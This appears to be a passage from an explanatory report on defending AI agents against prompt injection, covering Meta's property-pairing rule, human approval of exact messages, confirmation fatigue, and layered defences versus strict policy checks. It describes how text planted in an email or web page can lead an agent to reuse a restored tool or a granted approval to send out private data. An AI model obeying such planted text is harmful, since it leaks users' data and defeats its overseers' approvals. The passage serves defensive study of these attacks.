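Meta describes a travel assistant that reads untrusted web pages and has access to the user's private details, but has to ask before booking. Its research assistant browses the web freely, including untrusted pages, but does so in an isolated browser without the user's logins. Its internal coding agent can access sensitive systems and make changes, but reads only material from trusted authors.

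An agent may change from one pair to another during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal files. Restoring a tool is more dangerous. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent gets its email tool back while an old email is still in the model's input, and text planted in that email can then make the agent use the tool. Dongol advises restoring tools only in a fresh session.

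The rule limits the worst outcomes of an injection. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't stop false answers or an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a request without thinking.

### Approval by a person

Approving an exact message is safer than approving the use of a tool. Suppose the manager approves the use of the email tool for her next reply. Planted text can make the agent use that approval to send an email containing private data, and the software will then refuse her real reply. Dongol found that approving the exact recipient and text prevents this leak, with one small exception. An attacker who can time the message may learn whether the private data is identical to the reply she approved.

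Approval also takes time. If the shop receives 10,000 emails a month and the manager spends 20 seconds on each reply, approving them will take her about 56 hours a month. If five of the emails contain planted instructions and all five fool the agent, she will see one bad request in every 2,000, and few people would stay attentive under those conditions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue a weakness. Neither they nor Meta report how often this happens with agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

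A system can ask for approval less often by using labels to decide which actions need it. In the trace, software could approve replies that contain only the recipient's own data and show the manager the rest. A note that the address came from Ben's order would give her a specific reason to refuse. Randori's advance exceptions serve a similar purpose, but the model grants them when it writes the plan, so no person checks them.

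### The case for stronger models and more layers

The most useful agents often need all three of Meta's properties. The manager wants an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and answers customers while she does something else. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected designs that deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

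How much this matters depends on the agent's task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It did in 5 per cent of the workspace tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but in 43 to 44 per cent of the Slack and banking tasks. A shop agent that reports delivery dates can follow a fixed plan, but one that resolves any kind of customer complaint often can't.

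Some developers prefer stronger models with layered defences because they would rather accept a small risk of deception than lose half the tasks. They can cite the fall in attack success between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as evidence of rapid progress. Filters, narrow permissions, limits on outgoing data and monitoring can each catch some of the remaining attacks, and the agent can still change its plan when it learns something new. Meta calls layered defence critical because any one layer may fail, and is working on oversight agents that could take over some approvals. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also recommends that companies check who an agent is acting for and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds, because a valid login doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised.

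Willison replies that catching 95 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. Attacks tuned to a defence have repeatedly defeated filters and trained models that had done well against known attacks. Combining several of these defences helps less than their individual success rates suggest, because text that fools one model may fool the next. A policy check in ordinary code doesn't share that weakness, though it can miss attacks for other reasons.

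Better models also make the strict designs more practical. With its policies on, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks using OpenAI's o1 and 41 per cent using GPT-4o, because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the overhead of their separate channels also tended to fall as models improved. A capable model can plan within restrictions that leave a weaker one stuck, but it can't make a task safe if the task is to obey an unverified document.

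The shop can protect its agents in different ways. A customer's agent that can open only her own orders may be safe enough with a resistant model and ordinary permission checks. The manager's agent can open 4,000 orders, so it would be reasonable to add a policy that blocks Ben's address from going to Carla, even if that means more refused tasks.
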